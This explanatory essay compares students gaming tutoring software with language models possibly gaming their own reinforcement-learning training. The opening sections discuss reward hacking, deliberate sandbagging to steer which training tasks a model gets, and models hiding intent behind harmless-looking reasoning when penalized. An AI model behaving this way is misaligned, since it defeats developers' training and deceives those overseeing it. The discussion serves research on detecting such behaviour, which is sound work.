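# Could AI models game adaptive training the way students game tutoring systems?

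## What would it mean for a model to game its training?

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that teaches a subject by setting problems, helping the student with each one, and choosing later problems based on how the student does. Researchers have built them since the late 1960s, and for almost as long they have watched some students get through them without learning much. A student might click for hints until the answer appears, or type 1, 2, 3, 4 until the program accepts a number. Education researchers call this gaming the system.

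AI developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in similar loops. A training program gives the model tasks, measures how often it succeeds, and uses the results to pick further tasks or hints. Often another AI model picks them. Researchers have observed students gaming tutoring software in classrooms, and AI systems exploiting badly specified rewards. Whether a model could exploit its training loop the way students exploit tutoring software is a newer question. There is little direct evidence of a model steering its own sequence of training tasks, and much of the case for worrying about it is inference.

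### Tutoring systems

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes tutoring software as two nested loops. The inner loop runs once for every step of a problem. If a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 enters 3x = 15, that line is a step, and the program can mark it right or wrong and offer a hint about what to do next. Tutors differ in how readily they give hints. Andes, a physics tutor, colors each step green or red and gives a hint only when the student clicks for one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, used in high schools, also gives one unasked after two wrong steps in a row. Many tutors order their hints from vague to specific, and the last one, the bottom-out hint, gives the answer.

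The outer loop runs once per problem, mainly to choose the next one. To do this, the program needs some idea of what the student already knows, so it keeps a running estimate of the student's ability, usually skill by skill, called a learner model. VanLehn points out that steps take place on the screen, but learning takes place in the student's mind, where no program can observe it. The learner model is therefore always a guess based on typed answers and clicks.

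Many tutors also have a mastery rule, which determines when the program treats a skill as learned and moves on. In the Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs from Carnegie Mellon University, a step counts toward mastery only if the student gets it right on the first try, as Baker, Corbett and colleagues explained in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004). This makes guessing less useful, since a correct fourth guess earns no credit toward mastery. But a patient enough student could still advance without learning, because the program eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers reported moving slow students on to the next lesson so that they would not fall too far behind.

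### Reinforcement learning of a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then usually train it on examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning typically comes next. In this stage, the model attempts a task without being shown the right words, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

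*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers train language models with reinforcement learning. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and it receives a numerical reward when it ends. On a math problem, the reward might be 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. On a programming task, it might depend on whether the code passes a set of tests. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers can get the reward from a separate model trained on human preferences or from another language model acting as judge. An update then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make rollouts like the successful ones more likely.

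A raw reward is a crude guide for the update, because success means little on a task that the model nearly always solves and a good deal on one that it nearly always fails. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, one of the two methods that dominate current practice, deals with this by scoring each rollout against others on the same task. The model makes $k$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from a single prompt $x$, and they earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

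$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

(The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the push and leaves its direction alone.) Leaving out refinements that keep each change small, the update moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces that rollout from that prompt. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

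Suppose two of eight rollouts on a problem succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight had succeeded or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem in that round. With rewards of 0 and 1, the group average is also the solve rate, the share of rollouts that succeed, so GRPO produces an estimate of difficulty as a by-product. Trainers have a reason to use this estimate, because problems the model always or never solves waste computation.

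That is one motive for an adaptive curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that changes with the learner's measured performance. Yang and colleagues describe a method called E2H, which orders problems from easy to hard by success rate, and another called DARS, which estimates difficulty from rollouts and then spends extra computation on the problems the model mostly fails. Training can also vary the amount of help. A method called R³ starts the model near the end of a worked solution and moves the starting point backward during training, so the model must supply more of the solution over time.

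### The diagnosis loop

Tutoring and this kind of model training share a cycle, the diagnosis loop, which has four steps.

1. Attempt: the learner works on a task.
2. Estimate: the system uses the result to revise its estimate of what the learner can do.
3. Choice: the system picks the next task, or the next piece of help, in light of the estimate.
4. Update: the learner changes, and the cycle starts again.

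The student solving 3x + 5 = 20 correctly subtracts 5 from both sides on her first try. The program raises its estimate of the chance that she has this skill. Once the estimate passes a threshold (95% is common), the program stops giving her such problems and moves on to equations with x on both sides. Ideally, the practice has also taught her something.

If a model solves a geometry problem in two rollouts out of eight, the training program records a solve rate of 25% and keeps problems of that difficulty in the pool. It drops a problem that the model solved all eight times, and may attach a hint to one that the model never solved. The update changes the weights, so the next rollouts come from a slightly different model. The update often happens before the next choice of task, but the order doesn't affect the argument.

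In *Regulative Loops, Step Loops and Task Loops*, VanLehn (2016) later proposed treating both of his tutoring loops as cases of a more general loop that repeatedly compares performance with a standard and gives advice on closing the gap. Model training fits the comparison part of this description better than the advice part, because a student can ignore a tutor's advice, but GRPO changes the model's weights directly.

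Tutoring systems and adaptive training share a weakness. Both estimate what a learner knows from its visible results, then use that estimate to choose what to teach next. If a student or model gets right answers without learning the material, the estimate will be wrong, and the error will affect both the choice of material and later estimates.

### What counts as gaming

Students game a tutoring system when they try to succeed by "exploiting properties of the system rather than by learning the material", according to *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues. Other definitions are similar, but this one is the most useful here. In an earlier classroom study, published in 2004, Baker and colleagues had observers watch one student at a time for 20 seconds and record gaming if they saw several rapid, systematic wrong answers or requests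 for help.

The same study distinguished cheating, which breaks a system's rules, from gaming, which generally uses its loopholes. Companies that prepare students for the SAT, the American college admissions test, teach them to guess better by studying how the questions are constructed. Most people find this acceptable, but not copying a neighbor's answers. Likewise, a model that takes an answer from a hint in its prompt has broken no rule.

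Students were gaming computer instruction long before the behavior had that name. In *Gaming the System*, a retrospective on his own research, Baker credits the first report to Tait, Hartley and Anderson (1973), who wrote about instruction by teletype, a keyboard and printer connected to a computer. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* that researchers in the 1970s had noticed students taking the correct answer from the feedback and hurrying past the rest.

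Later researchers named particular tricks, such as the "hint abuse" that Aleven and Koedinger described in 2000. A high-school student had coined "sleazing" for the whole family of tricks, but the word was too insulting to catch on in print. Baker held a contest to find a better one. Desney Tan, later a researcher at Microsoft, won it with "gaming the system", and two papers introduced the term in 2004. Baker thought the new name helped researchers see what the tricks had in common and look for them in other kinds of software. He came to regret the "off-task" in the title of the 2004 classroom study, and after that paper he and his colleagues stopped treating gaming as a type of off-task behavior.

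A related term in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward by exploiting flaws in how developers defined it. Yang and colleagues describe a well-known example from a boat-racing game. The agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning, and it learned to circle a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly without finishing the race. Gaming a diagnosis loop can include reward hacking, but it also includes exploiting the hints, the ability estimate and the choice of tasks.

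The education researchers' definition needs one change before it applies to models. "Trying to succeed" assumes that the learner has a goal. That is a safe assumption about a twelve-year-old in a math class, but whether a model has a goal is part of what we want to find out. So for a model, gaming means succeeding in a learning system by exploiting its properties instead of learning the material, whether or not the model has anything like a goal.

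To apply the phrase "instead of learning the material," we also need a way to measure learning. The natural choice is a held-out test, whose tasks and results play no part in the diagnosis loop. If rewards rise while held-out scores stay flat, the model may be gaming its training, but it may also have only memorized the training problems. To establish gaming, an investigator still has to find the property that the model is exploiting.

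### Habit or plan

Suppose a training program attaches hints to hard problems, and a few rollouts copy a number from the hint without doing the mathematics. Those rollouts earn reward and have a positive advantage, so the update makes copying more likely. After many rounds the model copies routinely, without ever having needed to know that it was in training. This is unplanned exploitation, meaning gaming that training strengthens because it earns reward, with no plan on the model's part. Unplanned exploitation is enough to explain the boat in the racing game.

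Deliberate gaming differs in kind because the model acts on a belief about how its behavior will affect its training. For example, it might fail a problem on purpose because it expects success to lead to tasks that would change it in a way it disfavors. This is a form of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

Unplanned exploitation and deliberate gaming call for different evidence. If the exploitation is unplanned, the training record should show the behavior starting out rare, spreading as it earns reward, and fading with further training once designers remove the source of that reward. To show deliberate gaming, an experimenter would have to change what the model believes while keeping the tasks the same. Some prompts could state that failure leads to easier problems, others that it leads to harder ones, and others that nobody will use the results. A model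 acting on its beliefs should change its behavior in the direction the stated rule predicts, while a habit should stay much the same across all the prompts.

Even then, the experimenter would need prompts unlike those in training, since the model could simply have learned to react to a familiar phrase in a way that was rewarded. A positive result would show what a model can do in a situation designed for the experiment, but it would not show that the same thing happens in ordinary training.

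If a model wrote out a plan to game its training, that would strengthen the case that it was doing so. The absence of such a plan would be only weak evidence against gaming, because Yang and colleagues report that models learned to hide their intent behind harmless-looking text when researchers heavily penalized undesirable reasoning.

Students, too, often game a tutor without a deliberate plan. Zhang and colleagues analyzed recordings of ten university students who thought aloud while using a chemistry tutor. They divided the log of the students' actions into 117 short clips and judged that 39 involved gaming. During those clips, the students tended to talk at greater length, and they were more likely to remark on their errors and less likely to plan. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as reacting to problems more than managing them in advance. Ten people talking to a researcher are a small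 and unusual sample, but the result is a reason not to infer a plan from gaming alone, even in learners who are able to make one.

### Where students and models differ

Students bring their own goals to a tutoring system. Baker, Roll and colleagues, in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, start from the observation that these goals and attitudes can substantially affect how students use a tutor and how much they learn. One student wants to understand algebra, while another wants to finish before the bell. A model brings no such goals from outside its training. It enters reinforcement learning with habits from its earlier training on text, which the rewards then reshape. A student whose trick works gets to move on and can choose whether to use it again, whereas a trick that works in a rollout becomes more likely next time because the update reinforces it.

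The design of the software also shapes students' behavior, which makes the contrast less sharp. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which interface features, such as confusing toolbars and abstractly worded hints, accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times the share explained by traits such as interest in mathematics. Design probably matters at least as much for a model, because its habits come from the training itself, while students bring their own purposes. That is an inference from classrooms, and nobody measured it in models.

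Memory is the other large difference. A student remembers on Tuesday that rapid clicking worked on Monday. In the standard setup that Yang and colleagues formalize, a rollout begins from its prompt, and the model has only that prompt and the text it has produced so far. Earlier rollouts can influence it only through the changes they made to its weights. Those changes are enough to produce a habit. To follow a plan across several tasks, the model would also have to work out in every rollout, from the prompt or from knowledge stored in its weights, that it was in training and how the loop chose its tasks, and then arrive at a compatible plan afresh. A training setup that passed notes from one task to the next would make this easier.

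## How do students exploit hints and feedback?

Students who game a tutoring system usually either click rapidly through the hints until the answer appears or keep entering guesses until the program accepts one. Both tricks depend on features that designers added for students who are stuck.

### Clicking through hints

LearnLab's *Help abuse*, a glossary entry from a learning-research center in Pittsburgh, describes students who click "next" through a sequence of hints too fast to read them. They stop at the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, study it for a while, close it and type the answer in. The program marks the step correct and they go on to the next one.

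Aleven and Koedinger had already linked hint abuse to poorer learning in 2000, as Baker acknowledges. In 2006, Aleven and three colleagues reported how often it happened in one unit of the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. According to LearnLab, students abused hints on 36% of their actions. But that figure counts each click separately, so a student who clicks through five hints to reach one answer adds five actions to the total. Counting each burst of clicks as one action lowers the figure to 14%.

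Roll, Aleven and McLaren, in *The Help Tutor*, used log files to infer some of the mistaken beliefs behind students' poor use of help. Some students seem to think that only weak people ask for help, that making an error is better than asking for a hint, or that asking for hints always lowers their skill level. A student who avoids hints for that last reason is trying to influence the learner model, which comes close to deliberate gaming. However, the logs record only clicks, so the beliefs are the researchers' interpretation.

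### Guessing and rarer tricks

Guessing works when the program marks each answer immediately and there are few possible answers. Students enter 1, 2, 3 and so on, or click each checkbox in a set, until the program marks one right. On a menu with four options, a student who never repeats a guess needs 2.5 tries on average, which may well take less time than working out the answer.

*Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) mentions some rarer tricks. If a tutor saves a student's work only at the end of each problem, some students restart problems partway through. In online courses, some post irrelevant material to the class discussion. Others choose to work on material they have already memorized. This last trick is the closest to a learner steering its own curriculum, and it works only in software that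 lets students choose their tasks.

In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues report seeing students teach each other new ways to game, so two classes may game the same program differently.

### How often students game

In their 2004 study, Baker and colleagues observed 70 students, aged roughly 12 to 14, in five classrooms at two suburban schools. The students spent two class periods on a unit about scatterplots and took a short test before and after it. Observers watched the students in a preset order so that dramatic behavior would not attract their attention. They watched each student out of the corner of an eye and recorded only the first behavior they saw in each 20-second period. This gave them 563 observations, about eight per student.

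| Behavior | Share of time | Students seen doing it at least once | Correlation with final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about something other than the lesson | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Inactivity | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Solitary off-task behavior, such as reading a magazine | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

The 24% is probably an undercount, because eight observations of 20 seconds cover less than three minutes of a student's two class periods. If a student gamed 5% of the time, the observers had about a one-in-three chance of seeing it. Across tutoring systems, the 2008 article by Baker and colleagues puts the share of students who game at least some of the time at 10% to 40%.

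Gaming rates also vary with the software. Zhang and colleagues judged that a third of their clips involved gaming. They note that many earlier studies found rates of 3% to 10%. Tutors like theirs, which offer hints and support at every step, typically produce rates of 20% to 40%.

### Does gaming cause poor learning?

Of the four behaviors in the table, only gaming had a statistically significant correlation with the final test score. If gaming hurt learning only by using up time, talking should have hurt it more, because students spent nearly four times as long talking. So the correlation must depend more on something about gaming itself, or about the students who do it, than on lost time.

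Differences in what students knew beforehand seem to explain little of the correlation. It shrank only slightly, to −0.34, when Baker and colleagues controlled for the first test and for general academic achievement. The observers saw eight students gaming more than 10% of the time. These students had averaged 8% on the first test, and none had scored above 17%. Another 24 students had started just as low, averaging 7%, but the observers never saw them game. On the final test, the frequent gamers averaged 44% and the others 68%. Baker, Corbett and Koedinger (2004) report in *Detecting Student Misuse of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that frequent gamers learn only two-thirds as much as similar students who don't game.

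Eight students are very few, and the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). With about eight observations per student, a single sighting could put someone above the 10% line. Students with the same score on a first test may also differ in persistence or mood, which could affect both gaming and learning.

At the time, the researchers could not choose between two explanations. Perhaps students who game care more about finishing than learning, and so learn less throughout the lesson, even while working normally. Gaming would then be largely a symptom, and blocking it might accomplish little. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* also argues that a redesign that eliminates the behavior may only mask a motivational problem. Alternatively, students may game on the steps they find hardest, in which case even a little gaming would do real harm by removing the practice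 they most need.

Later evidence leans toward the second explanation. By 2008, work on detecting gaming had shown that students do game on steps they personally find difficult, according to Baker and colleagues. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, a later paper on detection methods, cites two further kinds of evidence. Interventions aimed at gaming have improved learning, and in one comparison lower levels of gaming fully mediated the benefit of an educational game. That means the game had no remaining advantage once the analysts accounted for how much less its players gamed the system. Baker and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in three studies of a digital learning game. Female students tended to learn more than male students, and a difference in gaming rates statistically explained the gap. (The 2004 study had found no relationship between gender and gaming.)

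These mediation results don't establish whether gaming itself affects learning, because nobody assigned students to game or not, and an unmeasured difference between students could influence both. Interventions are better evidence in principle, but some also give students extra exercises on the material they skipped, which might help on their own.

### Gaming that does no apparent harm

Some students game tutoring systems and still learn well. Baker and his colleagues called these students "GAMED-NOT-HURT", and called those who gamed and learned poorly "GAMED-HURT". In the same middle schools, the students they studied in 2004 gamed 88% more than those from 2003, but a smaller share of the gamers learned poorly. A simple rule that more gaming means less learning would not have predicted this.

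One plausible reason is that a student who rushes through steps she already understands misses little learning. Another is that a student who reaches the bottom-out hint may stop to work out why the answer is right, which turns the hint into a worked example. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) used the timing of students' actions to build an indicator of good use of bottom-out hints, and it correlated highly with learning gains. They concluded that it captured some kind of reasoning or self-explanation. Clicking quickly to the last hint therefore looks much the same in the first few seconds whether or not the student goes on to learn from it.

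### Is it the student or the lesson?

Researchers first looked for the causes of gaming in the students themselves. For a 2008 article, Baker and colleagues drew up 13 hypotheses and, in three studies, compared students' questionnaire answers with how often they gamed. Two studies used Cognitive Tutors, and the third covered 323 students using ASSISTments, another mathematics program. In ASSISTments, students gamed less if they thought they were good at math (a correlation of −0.26) or liked math class (−0.21), and more if they found many problems frustratingly hard (0.23). In one of the Cognitive Tutor studies, students who said they try to finish whatever they begin also gamed less (−0.26).

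These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in gaming. The most popular hypothesis, that students game because they care more about finishing than learning, had even less support. Of seven questions about goals, only one was marginally related to gaming.

Knowing the lesson predicted gaming better than knowing the student. In *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues compared the two predictors. In a middle-school tutor, the lesson accounted for 55% of the variation in gaming and the student for 16%. In an algebra tutor, each accounted for 18%, but the lesson model needed far fewer parameters. Gaming still depends partly on the student. Baker and colleagues found that students who gamed more in a scatterplot lesson tended to game more in a geometry lesson, although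 the correlation was only 0.22.

Baker and colleagues studied why students game some lessons more than others. A six-member team that included tutor designers and a mathematics teacher listed 79 ways in which lessons can differ, such as the reading level of the hints and the number of feasible answers at each step. The researchers described about twenty algebra lessons in these terms, then estimated how much students gamed each one by running a program that detects gaming on logs of about 1.2 million student actions.

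Statistical analysis grouped the 79 features into six factors, only one of which was significantly related to gaming. It accounted for 29% of the variation. Lessons that scored high on it tended to have icons with no obvious meaning, hints that referred to abstract principles, hints that did not improve later performance, and problems that used the same number for two different things. The researchers then added two features to the model: whether students could easily tell where to begin, and whether the lesson consisted of solving equations. The expanded model accounted for the 56% of the variation that Zhang and colleagues cite.

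The 56% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because twenty lessons are a small sample for screening 79 features, and some of the relationships could be chance. One item in the factor had the opposite relationship to the one expected, with students gaming more in lessons that lacked a particular flaw in the hints. The researchers attributed this to a single unusual lesson. Comparing the 56% directly with the questionnaire percentage is also misleading, because the 56% concerns differences between lessons and the questionnaire percentage concerns differences between students.

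The published study reported that students gamed more in lessons without problem scenarios, the short stories that put a calculation in context. *Erratum for Educational Software Features that Encourage and Discourage "Gaming the System"*, by Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues, corrected an analysis error in that result and reported that students gamed those lessons less than the lack of text alone would predict. Bottom-out hints were only marginally associated with gaming (p = 0.09).

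The natural test is to rebuild a tutor without the suspect features and see whether students game it less. Baker wrote in his retrospective that his group was running such an experiment. Until there are results from such a test, the idea that these lesson features lead to gaming is a promising hypothesis. It fits reasonably well with the questionnaire results, because a confusing lesson gives a struggling student more reasons to get frustrated.

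In the 2026 think-aloud study, Zhang and colleagues found that students talked more while gaming, averaging 105 words per clip against 74 in the other clips. Students read out or restated information from the program in 46% of the gaming clips, compared with 24% of the rest. In one gaming clip, a student read aloud a hint containing a molecular weight, said "Let's see what that means," and entered the number. Zhang and colleagues conclude that gaming students are still thinking, but in a way that relies on the program's feedback.

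The method itself may explain some of this. A student who calls up many hints while thinking aloud has more text to read out, so longer speech doesn't necessarily mean more thought. A researcher's presence also affects how students behave. Baker recalls a colleague whose students stopped gaming in her laboratory when she told them to, whereas students in classrooms typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

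### Language-model tutors

Students now also use tutors built on language models. These often have no fixed sequence of hints to click through, but a student can ask for the answer directly. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 500 conversations between university students and five AI tools. Four of the tools were optional and designed to support learning, mostly with guiding questions and hints. The fifth was an unrestricted assistant that computer science students could use for all their coursework.

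The researchers had GPT-5 rate whether students were exploring ideas or seeking answers, and its ratings correlated at 0.72 with human ratings. It classified 92% of conversations with the unrestricted assistant as answer-seeking and 2% as exploratory, compared with 66.5% and 15.5% for the other four tools. The courses differed in many ways besides the tool, so the restrictions may not explain the gap. Seeking answers also isn't always gaming. One of the tools quizzed medical sciences students on past exam questions, and its users had the lowest scores for exploration even though they were using it as intended.

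Kobler and colleagues scored each conversation from 0 to 1 for how much the student resisted guidance. Students most often avoided the guidance by ignoring it (49%), followed by rewording the question to get around it (21%) and asking outright for the answer (18%). But the average score was only about 0.23, with or without restrictions, so students also accepted a good deal of guidance.

One biochemistry course used two of the tools, one after the other. The first asked questions but would give an answer if a student pressed for it, and its resistance score was 0.16. The second gave only guiding questions until the student showed understanding, and its score was 0.33. Stricter tutoring may provoke more resistance. But the second tool also came later in the semester, and almost 60% of its use fell in a single exam week, when tired students might have resisted either tool.

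The paper's abstract emphasizes students pasting in assignment questions word for word, but the paper's data give little support for this emphasis. Human raters saw no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they rated. For the quiz tool, automated methods flagged 72% of conversations as assignment-related, while the human raters flagged only 7%. The study did not test what students learned, so it cannot show whether getting answers this way harmed them.

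When a language model grades assignments, students can also manipulate it to raise their scores. Kobler and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Chiang and colleagues on a course with more than 1,000 students, where a language model evaluated the assignments. Some students got the model to print the specific text that earned a high score, even though their work didn't meet the grading criteria.

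## Can a learner fool the diagnosis itself?

Copying an answer from a hint gets a student past one step of one problem. How much practice she gets after that depends on the tutor's estimate of her skill. If the copied answer raises that estimate, she will miss practice she needs. A learner can also lower the estimate by failing on purpose, which gets her easier tasks. The evidence on overestimates comes mainly from tutoring, and the evidence on deliberate failure comes mainly from adaptive testing.

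### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Many tutors estimate knowledge with a method that Corbett and Anderson set out in *Knowledge tracing* (1994). *Bayesian knowledge tracing* treats a skill as either learned or not learned, and keeps a probability $p$ that the student has learned it. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching slides, it is still the most widely used method of its kind at scale. It needs four numbers for each skill:

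- the prior, which is the value of $p$ before the student has practiced;
- the guess rate $G$, the chance of a right answer from a student who lacks the skill;
- the slip rate $S$, the chance of a wrong answer from a student who has it;
- the learning rate $T$, the chance that a student who lacks the skill picks it up at any one opportunity to use it.

Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, give the formulas. After each answer, the tutor first revises $p$ in light of the evidence, using Bayes' theorem:

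$$p_{\text{right}} = \frac{p(1-S)}{p(1-S) + (1-p)G} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{pS}{pS + (1-p)(1-G)}$$

It then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p_{\text{evidence}} + (1 - p_{\text{evidence}})\,T$$

where $p_{\text{evidence}}$ is whichever of the two revised values applies.

Suppose a skill has a prior of 0.2, a guess rate of 0.2, a slip rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. A student who doesn't have the skill guesses correctly. Her answer raises the estimated probability that she has it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or 0.53. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.47, which brings the estimate to about 0.58. A second lucky guess raises it to 0.87 and a third to 0.97. The Cognitive Tutors' mastery rule requires 0.95, so the program stops giving her practice in the skill even though she hasn't learned it.

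A student who guesses right one time in five will get her first three answers right by luck less than 1% of the time. A bigger problem is a student who beats the assumed guess rate without knowing the material, for example by ruling out the silly options on a menu. The formula can't distinguish her method from knowledge. Designers can compensate by assuming a higher guess rate, but then honest students have to solve extra problems. In this example, a guess rate of 0.5 raises the number of consecutive right answers needed for mastery from three to six.

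### First attempts only

According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, knowledge tracing normally counts only first attempts, as the Cognitive Tutors do, and usually treats a request for help as an error. Otherwise, students could quickly be rated as having mastered a skill by guessing rapidly or clicking through hints. In the example above, the estimate for a student who asks for a hint at every opportunity falls from 0.2 to about 0.11 and stays there. It never reaches zero because the formula includes a 10% chance that she learns the skill each time, whether or not she reads anything.

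This scoring penalizes honest students. If a student with an estimate of 0.58 asks for a hint to check her thinking, her estimate drops to 0.23, exactly as if she had answered wrong. Roll and colleagues counted it as a mistaken belief that asking for hints always lowers a student's skill level, but under this rule the belief is nearly right for the first action on a step. Later hints on that step don't affect the estimate. A student who has already made one mistake can therefore click through to the bottom-out hint without lowering her estimate further, so the rule does more to keep the learner model accurate than to make sure she learns.

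Knowledge tracing also can't detect help from outside the program, because it treats a correct first attempt the same way whether the student or someone else thought of the answer. Corbett and colleagues note that high-school students at neighboring computers help each other, which can be good teaching but makes knowledge tracing less valid.

Students at the same high schools could also move on without mastering a section's skills. The tutors capped the number of problems in each section so that classes would get through the curriculum. A student who mastered every skill "graduated" from the section, and one who reached the cap first was "promoted". At the researchers' main Pittsburgh site, an average of only 18% of students graduated from each section. Since most students moved on without satisfying the mastery rule, a student in a hurry often had no need to fool it.

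### Shallow rules

Even when students work through a tutor as intended, the learner model tends to overrate them. In one study that Corbett and colleagues describe, 25 students used a tutor for the programming language Lisp until it rated every rule in five sections as mastered. The learner model predicted that they would get about 90% of the exercises right on three tests, but they got 83%.

Two follow-up studies examined why some students fell short of their predicted scores. Loss of motivation didn't fit, because these students had worked longer on the test than the others. Forgetting didn't fit either, because the order in which students met the material didn't affect the size of the prediction error. The remaining explanation was that some students had learned rules that worked on the tutor's problems but not on the test.

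One example the researchers give is the skill meter, an on-screen panel that shows the learner model's estimate for each skill and puts a check mark beside the mastered ones. A student can learn to choose whichever operation has no check mark yet. The student is then using the displayed diagnosis as a clue to the answer, and each right answer raises the model's estimate of the student's skill.

A student could pick up such a rule simply because it works, so this resembles unplanned exploitation. But the researchers reached the explanation partly by elimination, and the skill-meter rule is an illustration, with no count of how many students used it. The model did overrate students more when they knew less of the underlying facts (a correlation of −0.63), which gives the explanation some support, but weak factual knowledge could also hurt test scores in other ways.

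The mastery rule was still useful. Of the students who practiced until they satisfied it, 56% scored at least 90% on the tests, compared with 24% of 21 others who did only the required problems.

### Can gaming spoil the estimates for everyone?

Developers usually set the guess, slip and learning rates by fitting them to the records of earlier students. If those students gamed the tutor, its estimates of what later students know could be less accurate, even for students who never game it. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters by adding simulated gaming to two sets of real records, one from 1,709 middle-school students using ASSISTments and the other from 59 high-school students using a Cognitive Tutor for algebra.

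The researchers set aside a fifth of the data and altered the rest to simulate gaming at rates of 5%, 25% and 50%. They trained three kinds of learner model on the altered records: Bayesian knowledge tracing, a model based on logistic regression, and a neural network. They then checked how well each predicted the answers in the unaltered fifth.

They measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

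| Simulated behavior | Change to the records | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Right answers became wrong, with a response time of one second | −15.2% |
| Hint abuse | Three to five rapid hint requests, followed in half the cases by a fast right answer | −1.83% (ASSISTments only) |
| Trying answers in turn | Fast wrong answers, then a right one | About 0 |

The simulated random guesses were always wrong, although real guesses are sometimes right. The large drop for random guessing therefore shows what happens when students look less able than they are, and has little bearing on the student who was credited with mastery after three lucky answers. The largest drop, 28%, came from the regression model when half the records were poisoned in this way.

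Liu and colleagues designed the hint-abuse simulation to make students look more able, and it changed AUC only slightly. They suggest that the models absorb some kinds of gaming. Bayesian knowledge tracing, for example, can treat the odd pattern as ordinary guesses and slips. But the small change isn't very reassuring, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If gaming raised every student's estimate without changing the order, AUC would stay the same, but students would reach 0.95 too soon.

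The researchers left estimates of mastery and the choice of later tasks to future work. They expect students who abuse hints to get material that is too hard, and students who answer carelessly to get material that is too easy. Both predictions are plausible, but this experiment didn't test them.

### Adaptive tests

A computerized adaptive test repeatedly diagnoses a student's ability without teaching. *Practical issues in CAT programming* (Wise and Kingsbury, 2000) describes one common design. The test starts at the level of the student's previous score, or at the grade average if there is no previous score. It then selects the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about the student's ability, updates its estimate after the answer, and repeats. The changes in difficulty get smaller as the estimate stabilizes.

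Many such tests place people and questions on the same scale, in units called logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One extra logit of ability raises it to 73%, and three raise it to 95%. Since the test selects questions near each person's level, strong and weak examinees can both get about half their answers right, so the score has to account for how hard the questions were.

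### The Wainer strategy

If an adaptive test lets examinees change earlier answers, an examinee could answer every question wrong on purpose, so that the test keeps getting easier, and then go back and correct everything. Later researchers call this the Wainer strategy and credit the idea behind it to the 1993 journal version of a 1992 paper by Wainer. *Some Practical Considerations When Converting to Linearly Administered Test* (Wainer, 1992) warned that four common testing practices make less sense in adaptive tests.

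Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, considered this under ideal conditions for the cheater, with a 30-question test and unlimited changes on review. The most anyone could gain was 0.2 logits, which would raise a 50% chance of answering a question correctly to about 55%. Only lower-ability examinees could gain even that. Highly able ones always lost, because perfect answers to very easy questions are weak evidence of high ability. A single mistake on review left a cheater worse off than an honest examinee. A cheater who accidentally left the test before making the corrections could lose 8 logits or more, which would turn even odds of a correct answer into about 3,000 to 1 against.

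Even one slip on review can sharply lower an examinee's estimated ability. Suppose an examinee with an ability of 1 logit gets 30 questions, all with a difficulty of −3. On review, she has a 98% chance of answering each one correctly. If she gets 29 right, the ability that best fits her answers is −3 + ln(29/1), or about 0.4, which is well below her true level. With 28 right, it falls to about −0.4. She needs a perfect score to get an estimate above her true level, and she has a 58% chance of achieving that.

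Maximum likelihood, a common scoring method, estimates a learner's ability as the value that makes the observed answers most probable. A perfect score has no such value, because a higher ability always fits the answers slightly better. The test's designers therefore have to choose the value themselves, and a high one benefits learners who cheat to get a perfect score.

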